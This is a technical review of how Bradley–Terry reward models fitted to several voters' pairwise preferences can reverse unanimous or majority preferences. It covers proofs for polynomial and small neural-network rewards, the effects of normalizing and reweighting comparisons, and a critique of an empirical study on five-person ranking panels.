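The next step is to choose the features of these other responses. They lie on k parallel lines, y = −2x + 1 up to y = −2x + k, with k + 1 responses on each line. Each response is at the point on its line where −x − y equals its free reward. For instance, the response with reward 0.27 is at (1.27, −1.54). The polynomial −x − y then matches the free rewards exactly, and no polynomial can have a lower loss than the best free rewards.

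No other polynomial of degree k does as well, apart from those that differ only by an added constant. Once that constant is removed, the difference between two such polynomials is zero at all the responses. On each line, the difference is a one-variable polynomial of degree at most k with k + 1 zeros, so it is zero along the whole line. It must therefore be a multiple of the product of the k linear expressions that define the lines, and the multiplier must be a constant. The difference is also zero at c, which is on none of the lines, so the multiplier is zero.

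Finally, c′ moves from (0, 0) to (δ, δ). For small enough δ, the best polynomial stays close to −x − y and gives c′ a reward of about −2δ, compared with 0 for c. This reverses the unanimous preference and contradicts the majority ranking, which the polynomial x would reproduce.

The fitted reward penalizes both helpfulness and harmlessness, although every voter likes one of them and none dislikes the other. On the disputed pairs, helpfulness rises only when harmlessness falls, so −x − y can match the majority's preference for helpfulness. Only the comparison of c′ with c shows what happens when both features improve together, and those two responses are too close together to have much influence on the fit.

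The construction also works with fewer responses. Placing k + 1 responses on the first line, k on the second, and so on down to two on the last still leaves only one best polynomial. The total is then (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 + 1, one more than a polynomial of degree k can fit freely. This is 4 responses for linear rewards, 7 for quadratics and 11 for cubics.

### Neural networks of fixed size

Theorem 3 extends the Pareto failure to small neural networks. With two input features x and y and k hidden units, the reward is

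r(x, y) = β + Σ αᵢ · max(0, aᵢx + bᵢy + ηᵢ), summed over the k units.

Each unit is zero on one side of a line and rises at a constant rate on the other. The reward surface therefore consists of flat, possibly sloping pieces that meet along at most k fold lines. These lines divide the plane into at most q = 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 pieces.

For every width k of at least two, the theorem gives a bound W and a profile of three voters on which every best network with parameters between −W and W reverses a unanimous preference. As in the polynomial case, the proof builds a target, here a network whose surface has k strips that all fall in the direction (1, 1) but differ in steepness. It puts 3q responses in each strip, positioned so that the target network reproduces the best free rewards when c and c′ coincide.

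Any other best network must give the responses the same rewards, up to an added constant. Its surface has at most q pieces, so at least three of the 3q responses in each strip lie on the same piece. No three responses are on a line, so those three determine the slope of that piece. The network must therefore reproduce all k slopes, which takes all k of its units. If the slopes are chosen suitably, its fold lines must then be parallel, and no unit is left to bend the surface near c. Every best network therefore has the same slope near c as the target.

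The last step moves c′ to c + δ(1, 2). Every voter then prefers c′ to c, but the reward of c′ is about 3δ lower. The construction uses 27 responses for a network with two hidden units and 1,683 for one with ten. The final continuity argument works because the bound on the parameters keeps the set of networks closed and bounded.

Hollender and Kraiczy state this theorem only for Pareto optimality, but its profile also gives a violation of pairwise majority consistency. Two of the three voters share a ranking that places c′ above c, and a single hidden unit, max(0, x), reproduces that ranking.

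### Which comes first, the model or the responses

Both theorems fix the size of the reward model first and then choose responses on which it fails. They do not give a single set of responses on which models of every size fail. In the quadratic example, all eight responses have different values of x, so a polynomial of degree seven in x alone can give them any rewards. On complete comparisons, its rewards would agree with the unanimous preference.

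A developer could therefore avoid the failure on a given dataset by using a large enough model, but the resulting reward can be very steep. In the quadratic example, a free fit puts c′ at least 0.5 above c. If δ is 0.001, the two responses are 0.0014 apart, so the reward must rise by at least 350 per unit of distance between them. The comparisons provide little information about how such a reward would score new responses nearby, and a limit on the network's parameters might prevent the network from representing it.

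Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but do not prove, that the failure extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on a frozen embedding, and to transformers with a fixed architecture and bounded parameters. Even a proof would leave open whether real text can produce the required features, because the existing constructions can place responses anywhere in a plane.

### What a finer embedding can gain

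A developer can also enrich a reward model by using an embedding that distinguishes more responses. In the split of excess loss by Dong and colleagues, both parts are averages over pairs:

excess loss = average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, predicted share).

Here p is the true win share of a pair, and p̃ is the average win share of all pairs that share its embedding. They call the two terms the embedding loss and the agreement cost.

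They illustrate the trade-off with three responses in a cycle, each beating the next in two thirds of comparisons. If the embedding separates all three, the embedding loss is zero, but the best rewards are all equal, so the agreement loss is about 0.038 when both responses in each pair are drawn at random. If the embedding merges two of them, every average share becomes one half, so the agreement loss is zero but the embedding loss is about 0.038. Merging responses here moves the loss from one term to the other without changing the total.

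Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the excess loss,

2e + (ℓ²/2) · P,

where e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. P is a weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle in which each majority exceeds one half by at least δ, and ℓ is the log-odds of 1/2 + δ. For the cycle above with a separating embedding and δ = 1/6, the bound is 0.012, about a third of the actual loss. They prove a similar bound for DPO, although it has 8e where the inequality they use supports only 2e.

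As the embedding becomes finer, the bounds on the two terms move in opposite directions, so Dong and colleagues conclude that very coarse and very fine embeddings can both be suboptimal. But if the finer embedding separates everything the coarser one does, any reward built on the coarser embedding can also be built on the finer one. With an unrestricted scoring function, refining the embedding therefore cannot raise the lowest achievable population loss, and the agreement cost of the best reward rises by at most as much as the embedding loss falls. The theorem instead applies to rewards whose predicted shares are no more lopsided than p̃, a class that changes with the embedding.

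This makes their experiments harder to interpret. They often found a minimum at an intermediate dimension, which exact fits with nested embeddings cannot produce. Overfitting does not explain the minimum, because the estimates for the real datasets use the full data. Incomplete training is one possible cause. In the DPO experiments, the policy stayed fixed while only the grouping of responses changed, so a rising agreement cost may reflect a poor policy.

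They also study repeated training, in which each round fits a reward and then makes high-reward responses more common in the next round's data. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss increased. Their update has no penalty for drifting from a reference model, so it keeps favouring higher-reward responses and can settle only when all the responses still in use have the same reward.

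Linear rewards reverse unanimous preferences because of their limited flexibility combined with an uneven set of comparisons, so the comparisons are a natural place to look for a remedy. Cycles do not explain these reversals, because a unanimous pair never belongs to a majority cycle of three responses. If all voters rank a above b and a majority prefers b to c, the same majority also prefers a to c.

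### Comparisons in every direction

For a linear reward, the vector x(a) − x(b) represents a comparison of a and b. Its direction determines which voters prefer a, and its length affects how strongly the pair influences θ. Hollender and Kraiczy use this to extend the Pareto test to pairs outside the dataset. Their test requires θ to give a positive reward to any direction that every voter likes, even if the data contain no comparison in that direction.

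Theorem 4 assumes that all comparisons have length 1 and point equally often in every direction, that each voter labels all of them, and that at least two voters have different directions. Under these assumptions, the best θ passes the extended test if the loss is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below, differentiable and rising at zero. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions, but the squared loss does not, because it rises again when the lead becomes too large.

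The proof starts with a single voter whose direction is v. Since the comparisons are spread evenly, this voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to v. For a fixed length, the loss falls as θ turns towards v. If θ′ has the same length as θ but is closer to v, we can rotate all the comparisons so that θ lands on θ′. The half of the directions that the voter likes rotates too, and the two losses are equal where it overlaps its old position. On the rest, θ′ agrees with the voter exactly as strongly as θ disagrees, so θ′ has the lower loss.

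Now suppose the best θ gives a negative reward to some direction x of length 1 that every voter likes. Reflecting θ in the hyperplane perpendicular to x gives

θ′ = θ − 2(θ·x)x,

which has the same length as θ. For voter i,

θ′·vᵢ − θ·vᵢ = −2(θ·x)(x·vᵢ).

This is positive, because θ·x is negative and x·vᵢ is positive. So θ′ is closer than θ to every voter's direction and lowers every voter's loss, which contradicts the assumption that θ was best. Hollender and Kraiczy turn θ towards x and rescale it instead of reflecting it, but the argument is the same. The reward of x can't be exactly zero either, because θ would then give a negative reward to some directions close to x that all voters also like.

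For Bradley–Terry, one can even calculate the direction of the best θ. The loss for a lead of s is

ln(1 + exp(−s)) = ½ · [ln(1 + exp(s)) + ln(1 + exp(−s))] − s/2.

The part in brackets is the same for s and −s, so with evenly spread comparisons its average depends only on the length of θ. The average of the remaining part, −s/2, is smallest when θ points along the sum of the voters' directions, each scaled to length 1. The fitted reward is therefore a compromise that gives each voter equal weight. It increases in every direction that all the voters like, because its parameters point along the sum of theirs after scaling.

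### When some directions have longer comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy note that the result still holds if the comparisons' lengths are not equal but vary at random, as long as they are bounded and independent of the direction and the voter. Proposition 1 shows that the result can fail when the lengths depend on direction. In the counterexample, the comparisons are still spread evenly over all directions, but their lengths trace an ellipse. Hollender and Kraiczy used GPT-6 to complete the proof and then checked it themselves.

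The proof uses two almost evenly matched groups with nearly opposite preferences and an ellipse that is almost a circle. A more stretched ellipse makes the effect easier to see. Suppose vertical comparisons are twice as long as horizontal ones, and the preferences of 60% of voters point at 45° and those of the other 40% at 224°, measured anticlockwise from the horizontal axis. Pareto optimality requires θ to point between 45° and 224°. If all comparisons have equal length, the fitted θ points at 47° and meets this requirement. If their lengths come from the ellipse, it points at about 40° and gives a negative reward to every direction that both groups like.

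The tilt happens because, while θ is small, a comparison's pull grows in proportion to its length, but its resistance to a larger θ grows with the square of its length. Long vertical comparisons therefore reduce the weight of the vertical feature relative to the horizontal one.

### Majorities still lose

Theorem 5 shows that evenly spread directions and equal lengths do not guarantee pairwise majority consistency. Suppose 60% of voters care only about the first feature and 40% only about the second. A reward agrees with the majority in every direction only if θ points along (1, 0), but the Bradley–Terry fit points along (0.6, 0.4). If response a has one unit less of the first feature than response b but two units more of the second, the fit rewards response a more than b, although 60% of voters prefer b.

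Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here. As the first group shrinks from 51% to 49% of voters, majority consistency requires θ to jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while the Bradley–Terry fit moves only from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). They suggest that many applications may call for this kind of gradual compromise, though someone who regards the majority's decision as binding could still reject it.

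This theorem also limits what one can conclude from the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, where Hollender and Kraiczy state that uniform coverage recovers "the axiomatic guarantees" in the limit, without separating the two tests. In the revised paper, they claim this only for Pareto optimality. Dong and colleagues also describe the work as showing that a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can enforce both tests, which is more than these theorems prove.

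### Normalizing comparisons in practice

Dividing each feature difference by its length takes little extra compute, because the reward model has already computed the features. It also addresses a real imbalance, because the length of the difference depends on the kind of comparison. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the two responses in a safety comparison differ in both meaning and style, so their features are far apart, while the features of reasoning pairs tend to be close together. Theorem 4 can fail when length varies with the kind of comparison in this way.

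Dividing by the length gives different results depending on what is divided. Hollender and Kraiczy divide the feature difference, and therefore the reward gap, before calculating the loss. Xie and colleagues leave the gap unchanged and divide the pair's loss. The table shows both methods on the earlier instance with a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and c′ = (−0.001, 0.0015), where everyone prefers c′ to c and two thirds of voters prefer a to b.

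| Fit | θ | Reward of c′ minus reward of c | Reward of a minus reward of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | (0.352, 0.171) | −0.0001 | +0.35 |
| Gap divided by length | (−0.19, 1.87) | +0.003 | −0.19 |
| Loss divided by length | (−3.9, 8.3) | +0.016 | −3.9 |

Both methods restore the unanimous preference but reverse the majority preference between a and b. The reversal is much larger when the loss is divided. Dividing the loss gives the close pair a very large weight, but the pair's reward gap remains tiny, so fitting it keeps changing θ until the other pairs fit poorly. With evenly spread directions and equal lengths, the same voters would produce a θ along (0.14, 0.47), which ranks all four responses in the majority's order. Equal lengths alone do not produce this ranking because the six comparisons cover only a few directions.

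Normalizing every feature difference to length 1 can even create a Pareto failure. Suppose the differences are (cos t, 2 sin t), with t spread evenly around the circle, so that they cluster around the vertical and are longer there. These differences form a stretched circle, and a linear reward can undo the stretch by rescaling θ, so the ordinary fit still respects all unanimous preferences. With 60% of voters at 45° and 40% at 226°, Pareto optimality requires θ to lie between −134° and 45°, and the ordinary fit points at 43°. If the developer normalizes the differences, their directions stay clustered and the fit moves to about 49°, which is outside the Pareto-optimal range.

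It is therefore safer to correct the spread of directions before correcting the lengths. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to detect an imbalance in the normalized differences. If the differences form a stretched version of an evenly spread cloud, rescaling the features so that variance is equal in every direction removes the imbalance completely. Real embeddings may have more complicated shapes, which no linear rescaling can make even.

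### Reweighting and collecting comparisons

Reweighting can help when the dataset contains many near-copies. In the earlier example with 100 responses around each of three points, a single distant response lost to the cluster around the origin despite unanimous support. If the developer weights the comparisons so that each cluster counts as one response, the fit ranks the distant response correctly. Procaccia and colleagues (2025), cited by Hollender and Kraiczy, reweight the Bradley–Terry loss to make it robust to near-copies.

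But weights can only rebalance comparisons that exist. If no pair of responses in the data differs in a certain direction, the developer has to find new responses that do. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that this requires control over how comparisons are sampled, which someone working with an existing dataset doesn't have. Written principles make it more practical to collect new data, because a model can judge the same pair against each principle with little effort, but the developer still has to find text whose features differ in the desired direction.

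Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons are enough. The exact guarantee is fragile when there are fewer voters than features. With three principles as the voters and 4,096 features, every θ that passes the extended test lies in a three-dimensional slice of the parameter space. A θ fitted to a finite random sample will usually lie slightly outside that slice. It can then misorder some pairs that differ mainly in ways none of the principles addresses, even though every principle slightly favours the same response. More data reduce the error but do not normally remove it.

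There is also no obvious standard for an even spread, because evenness depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose half the voters care only about the first feature and half only about the second. If the comparisons point evenly in all directions and have equal lengths, θ points along (1, 1). If the developer doubles the scale of the second feature and collects comparisons that are evenly spread on the new scale, θ points along (1, 2) in the original units. Both fits respect every unanimous preference, but they trade one feature for the other at different rates.

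## How often fitted rewards break the two tests

One profile is enough to prove that a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference, but measuring how often this happens takes real data in which several people judged the same pairs. In a study published in October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues used rankings by panels of five people and found that a linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of non-unanimous majority preferences.

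### A reward fitted to the tests directly

The paper compares Bradley–Terry with its own slack method. The slack method gives response a the reward θ·x(a) + ε(a) and makes the total size of the corrections ε as small as possible while passing both tests. To pass, the reward of a must exceed that of b by at least η = 0.00001 whenever all voters or a majority prefer a to b. Each coordinate of θ must lie between −1 and 1. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

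Majority cycles would make the conditions impossible to meet, so the method orders the responses by how many majority contests they lost, fewest first, and drops every majority preference that contradicts this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers a to b, any response that beats a by majority also beats b. Since b also loses to a, a has fewer losses and ranks higher.

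Nasipuri and colleagues discard the slack after fitting, since new responses have none, and count the pairs that θ alone puts in the wrong order. Minimizing the slack does not always lead to few reversals. In one of their examples, four responses have the values −3, −2, −1 and 60 on a single feature, and one voter ranks them −1 ≻ −2 ≻ 60 ≻ −3. The program returns a negative θ, which reverses four of the six pairs, while any positive θ would reverse only two.

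A second program, LP3, corrects this by adding a charge for each required preference:

λ · max(0, η − θ·(x(a) − x(b))).

The penalty is a hinge loss on majority labels, with a margin of η instead of 1. In the example, it makes θ positive. It measures how far each pair falls short of the margin, not how many pairs are reversed. Minimizing the number of reversed pairs would require an integer program, which Nasipuri and colleagues consider too slow to solve. LP2 is the simpler program without the penalty.

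### Artificial rankings

In the main synthetic experiment, 11 voters rank 50 responses, each of which has 25 random features. A random linear reward produces a reference ranking, and the voters' rankings are drawn from a Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it orders differently from the reference. A dispersion parameter ranges from 0, where every voter has the reference ranking, to 1, where all rankings are equally likely. Nasipuri and colleagues ran each setting with 20 random seeds.

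LP3 reversed the fewest unanimous and majority pairs across the range. Linear Bradley–Terry reversed substantially more, and its disadvantage grew with dispersion.

The results at high dispersion are hard to interpret. Fifty responses form 1,225 pairs, and 11 voters with random rankings all agree on a given pair with probability 1/1,024. Each seed therefore has about one unanimous pair, so the percentage of unanimous pairs reversed is based on roughly 24 pairs across all seeds. The majority preferences are also mostly due to chance. LP3 trains on the directions of these preferences, so it may reverse fewer of them only because it fits the noise more closely.

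### Five voters and four statements

The real data come from Google DeepMind's deliberation experiments, available in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, as a collection of 2,710 elections. In each election, five participants gave their opinions on a topic, a language model wrote four statements meant to combine those opinions, and the participants ranked the statements. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 elections at a time, turned each question and statement into 768 features with a pretrained sentence encoder, and fitted a single θ to all 500 questions.

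| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP2 | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| LP3 | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |

The three rates in each row are consistent only if about a quarter of the pairs are unanimous. Each question's four statements form six pairs, so 500 questions give at most 3,000 pairs, of which about 760 are unanimous. Bradley–Terry reversed around 17 of those and LP3 around 3.

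Unanimity is common in panels this small, and when a fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference, it overrules only five people, who may not represent anyone else. Majorities that aren't unanimous are even weaker evidence of what the wider population prefers. If 55% of a population prefers a to b, a random panel of five has a majority for b 41% of the time.

The panels also vary from question to question, whereas in Ge and colleagues' model the same voters judge every response and each has a linear reward. Two panels can disagree about very similar statements, but a reward computed from the text doesn't depend on who is on the panel.

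### The scored pairs are the training pairs

Nasipuri and colleagues count reversals on the same pairs they used for fitting. They motivate LP3 by the need to score unseen responses, but they don't test it on held-out questions. All the rates in the table therefore measure how well each method fits known preferences.

With 768 features, a linear reward can fit many majority rankings. Even if the 500 rankings were random, about 1,000 features in general position would almost always allow some θ to reproduce all of them. LP3's low violation rates are therefore partly due to its many parameters, and they don't show that it would order new statements better than Bradley–Terry.

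The comparison also favours LP3 because its penalty applies to exactly the preferences that are later checked, and it gives a 3–2 vote the same weight as a 5–0 vote. Bradley–Terry is fitted to the vote shares, so it may violate a narrow majority preference to fit a wider one better.

The 22.71% figure is not the rate at which Bradley–Terry fails pairwise majority consistency. That test is pass-or-fail, and it applies here only if some θ reproduces the whole majority ranking. Even LP3 reversed some pairs, so it is unclear whether such a θ exists for these data. The figure also leaves out the majority preferences that the method dropped to break cycles.

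### Whether Bradley–Terry had a fair run

Nasipuri and colleagues limited each coordinate of θ to between −1 and 1 for every method. This hardly affects the linear programs, because they require a lead of only 0.00001. Bradley–Terry needs a lead of 1.39 to match a 4–1 vote, and on a unanimous pair a larger lead always lowers the loss. Four statements on the same question can have similar features, so leads of that size on hundreds of pairs may require coordinates beyond the limit. The one-voter example by Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a limit on the length of θ can by itself reverse a unanimous preference.

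The optimizer may also have stopped too early. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry with a general-purpose routine that stopped after 100 iterations or at a tolerance of 0.000001, which are the defaults of SciPy's *minimize(method='SLSQP')*. For 768 parameters, 100 iterations may be too few, and they do not report whether the runs converged. The runs took about 50 minutes, compared with 12 for LP3. In smaller runs on 100 questions, the time rose almost in proportion to the number of features, from 23 seconds with 25 features to 89 seconds with 100. That pattern would arise if the routine estimated the slope of the loss by changing one parameter at a time, as SciPy does when the user supplies no formula for the slope.

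Fitting Bradley–Terry with linear rewards is a convex problem with well-tested solvers, so it would be easy to repeat the run without the cap and check that it converged. The 2.24% and 22.71% rates come from one capped fit that may not have converged, and the exact minimum of the loss could give higher or lower rates.

### Which reversals were avoidable

There are about 760 unanimous pairs and 768 features, and a voter's preferences on one question cannot form a cycle. So some θ orders all of these pairs correctly, unless the embeddings have unusual linear dependences between questions. A linear reward could therefore probably have avoided all of Bradley–Terry's roughly 17 unanimous reversals and all three of LP3's.

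The likelihood alone did not cause these violations either, since a Bradley–Terry fit with a free reward for each statement would have respected all of these preferences. The experiment can't distinguish between the remaining explanations, which are the mechanism in the 2024 theorem, the cap and an unfinished fit.

LP3 shows that some θ reverses only 1.72% of the other majority pairs. Bradley–Terry reverses 22.71%, so at least 20.99 percentage points were avoidable on the training data. The rest may be unavoidable for any linear reward, but the paper does not compute the minimum reversal rate.

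Part of the avoidable share would remain even with free rewards, because the fit would then rank each question's statements by Borda count. With five voters and four statements, a Borda ranking can reverse only 3–2 majorities. In a 4–1 vote for a over b, four voters place a at least one position higher and the fifth places b at most three positions higher, so a comes out ahead. If voters' rankings were random, Borda would reverse about 6% of the non-unanimous majority pairs and tie another 10%. Real rankings aren't random, and a Borda count on the same 500 questions would give the actual figure. But 6% is far below 22.71%, which suggests that most of the reversals came from the linear restriction, the cap or the optimizer rather than from adding up win shares.

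### When features are scarce

Nasipuri and colleagues also reduced the number of features with principal component analysis and repeated the comparison. The table gives the share of pairs reversed in six of the settings.

| Questions | Features | Unanimous, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous, LP3 | Other majority, Bradley–Terry | Other majority, LP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 14.93% | 13.69% | 36.53% | 32.52% |
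| 100 | 100 | 5.70% | 5.91% | 29.03% | 17.26% |
| 500 | 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 31.40% | 28.17% |
| 500 | 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% | 29.69% | 24.73% |
| 500 | 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 26.35% | 16.12% |
| 500 | 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% | 22.71% | 1.72% |

With 500 questions and any reduced number of features, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than LP3, a method designed around the two tests, although it reversed more pairs overall. This is probably because Bradley–Terry gives more weight to lopsided votes. When θ is zero, a unanimous pair contributes five times as much to the Bradley–Terry gradient as a 3–2 pair with the same feature difference, whereas LP3 treats the two pairs alike.

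LP3's advantage at 768 features appears to come mainly from the ratio of features to questions. With one feature per question, LP3 reversed 14.5% of all pairs in the 100-question data and 13.3% in the 500-question data. With about 1.5 features per question, it reversed 1.4%.

The rates in the table are hard to apply to real reward models. A linear reward head with 4,096 features, trained on 50,000 prompts, has fewer than 0.1 features per prompt. That is lower than any ratio in the experiments, where fewer features meant more reversals. But the experiments used a frozen sentence encoder whose training was unrelated to these rankings. Developers often train the layers below the reward head too, which lets the features adapt to the preferences. Reversals in such models could therefore be more or less common than in the table.

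### No second count

No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how many unanimous or majority preferences a fitted reward model reverses on real data with several labels per pair. Rawat's thirty runs used simulated voters. Dong and colleagues used real preference datasets but measured excess loss, which doesn't show how many pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. The ranking errors reported for DPO are mostly measured against a single recorded label.

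Suitable data are scarce. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, found two well-known datasets unusable for comparing annotators on the same item. In PRISM, only one participant rates each conversation, and HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without identifying the annotators. MultiPref is more promising because two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagree on 50.1% of them, so all four annotators can agree on at most half.

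Collecting several labels per pair doesn't guarantee a stable majority. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how the same annotator scored similar prompts. The median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts, and the median annotator in another dataset, PluriHarms, did so on about a third. Some of these differences may be justified, since the prompts weren't identical. Still, if people are this changeable, one voter answering differently on another day could reverse a 3–2 majority. A future count would be more informative if researchers reported 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 votes separately and asked some voters to judge the same pair twice.
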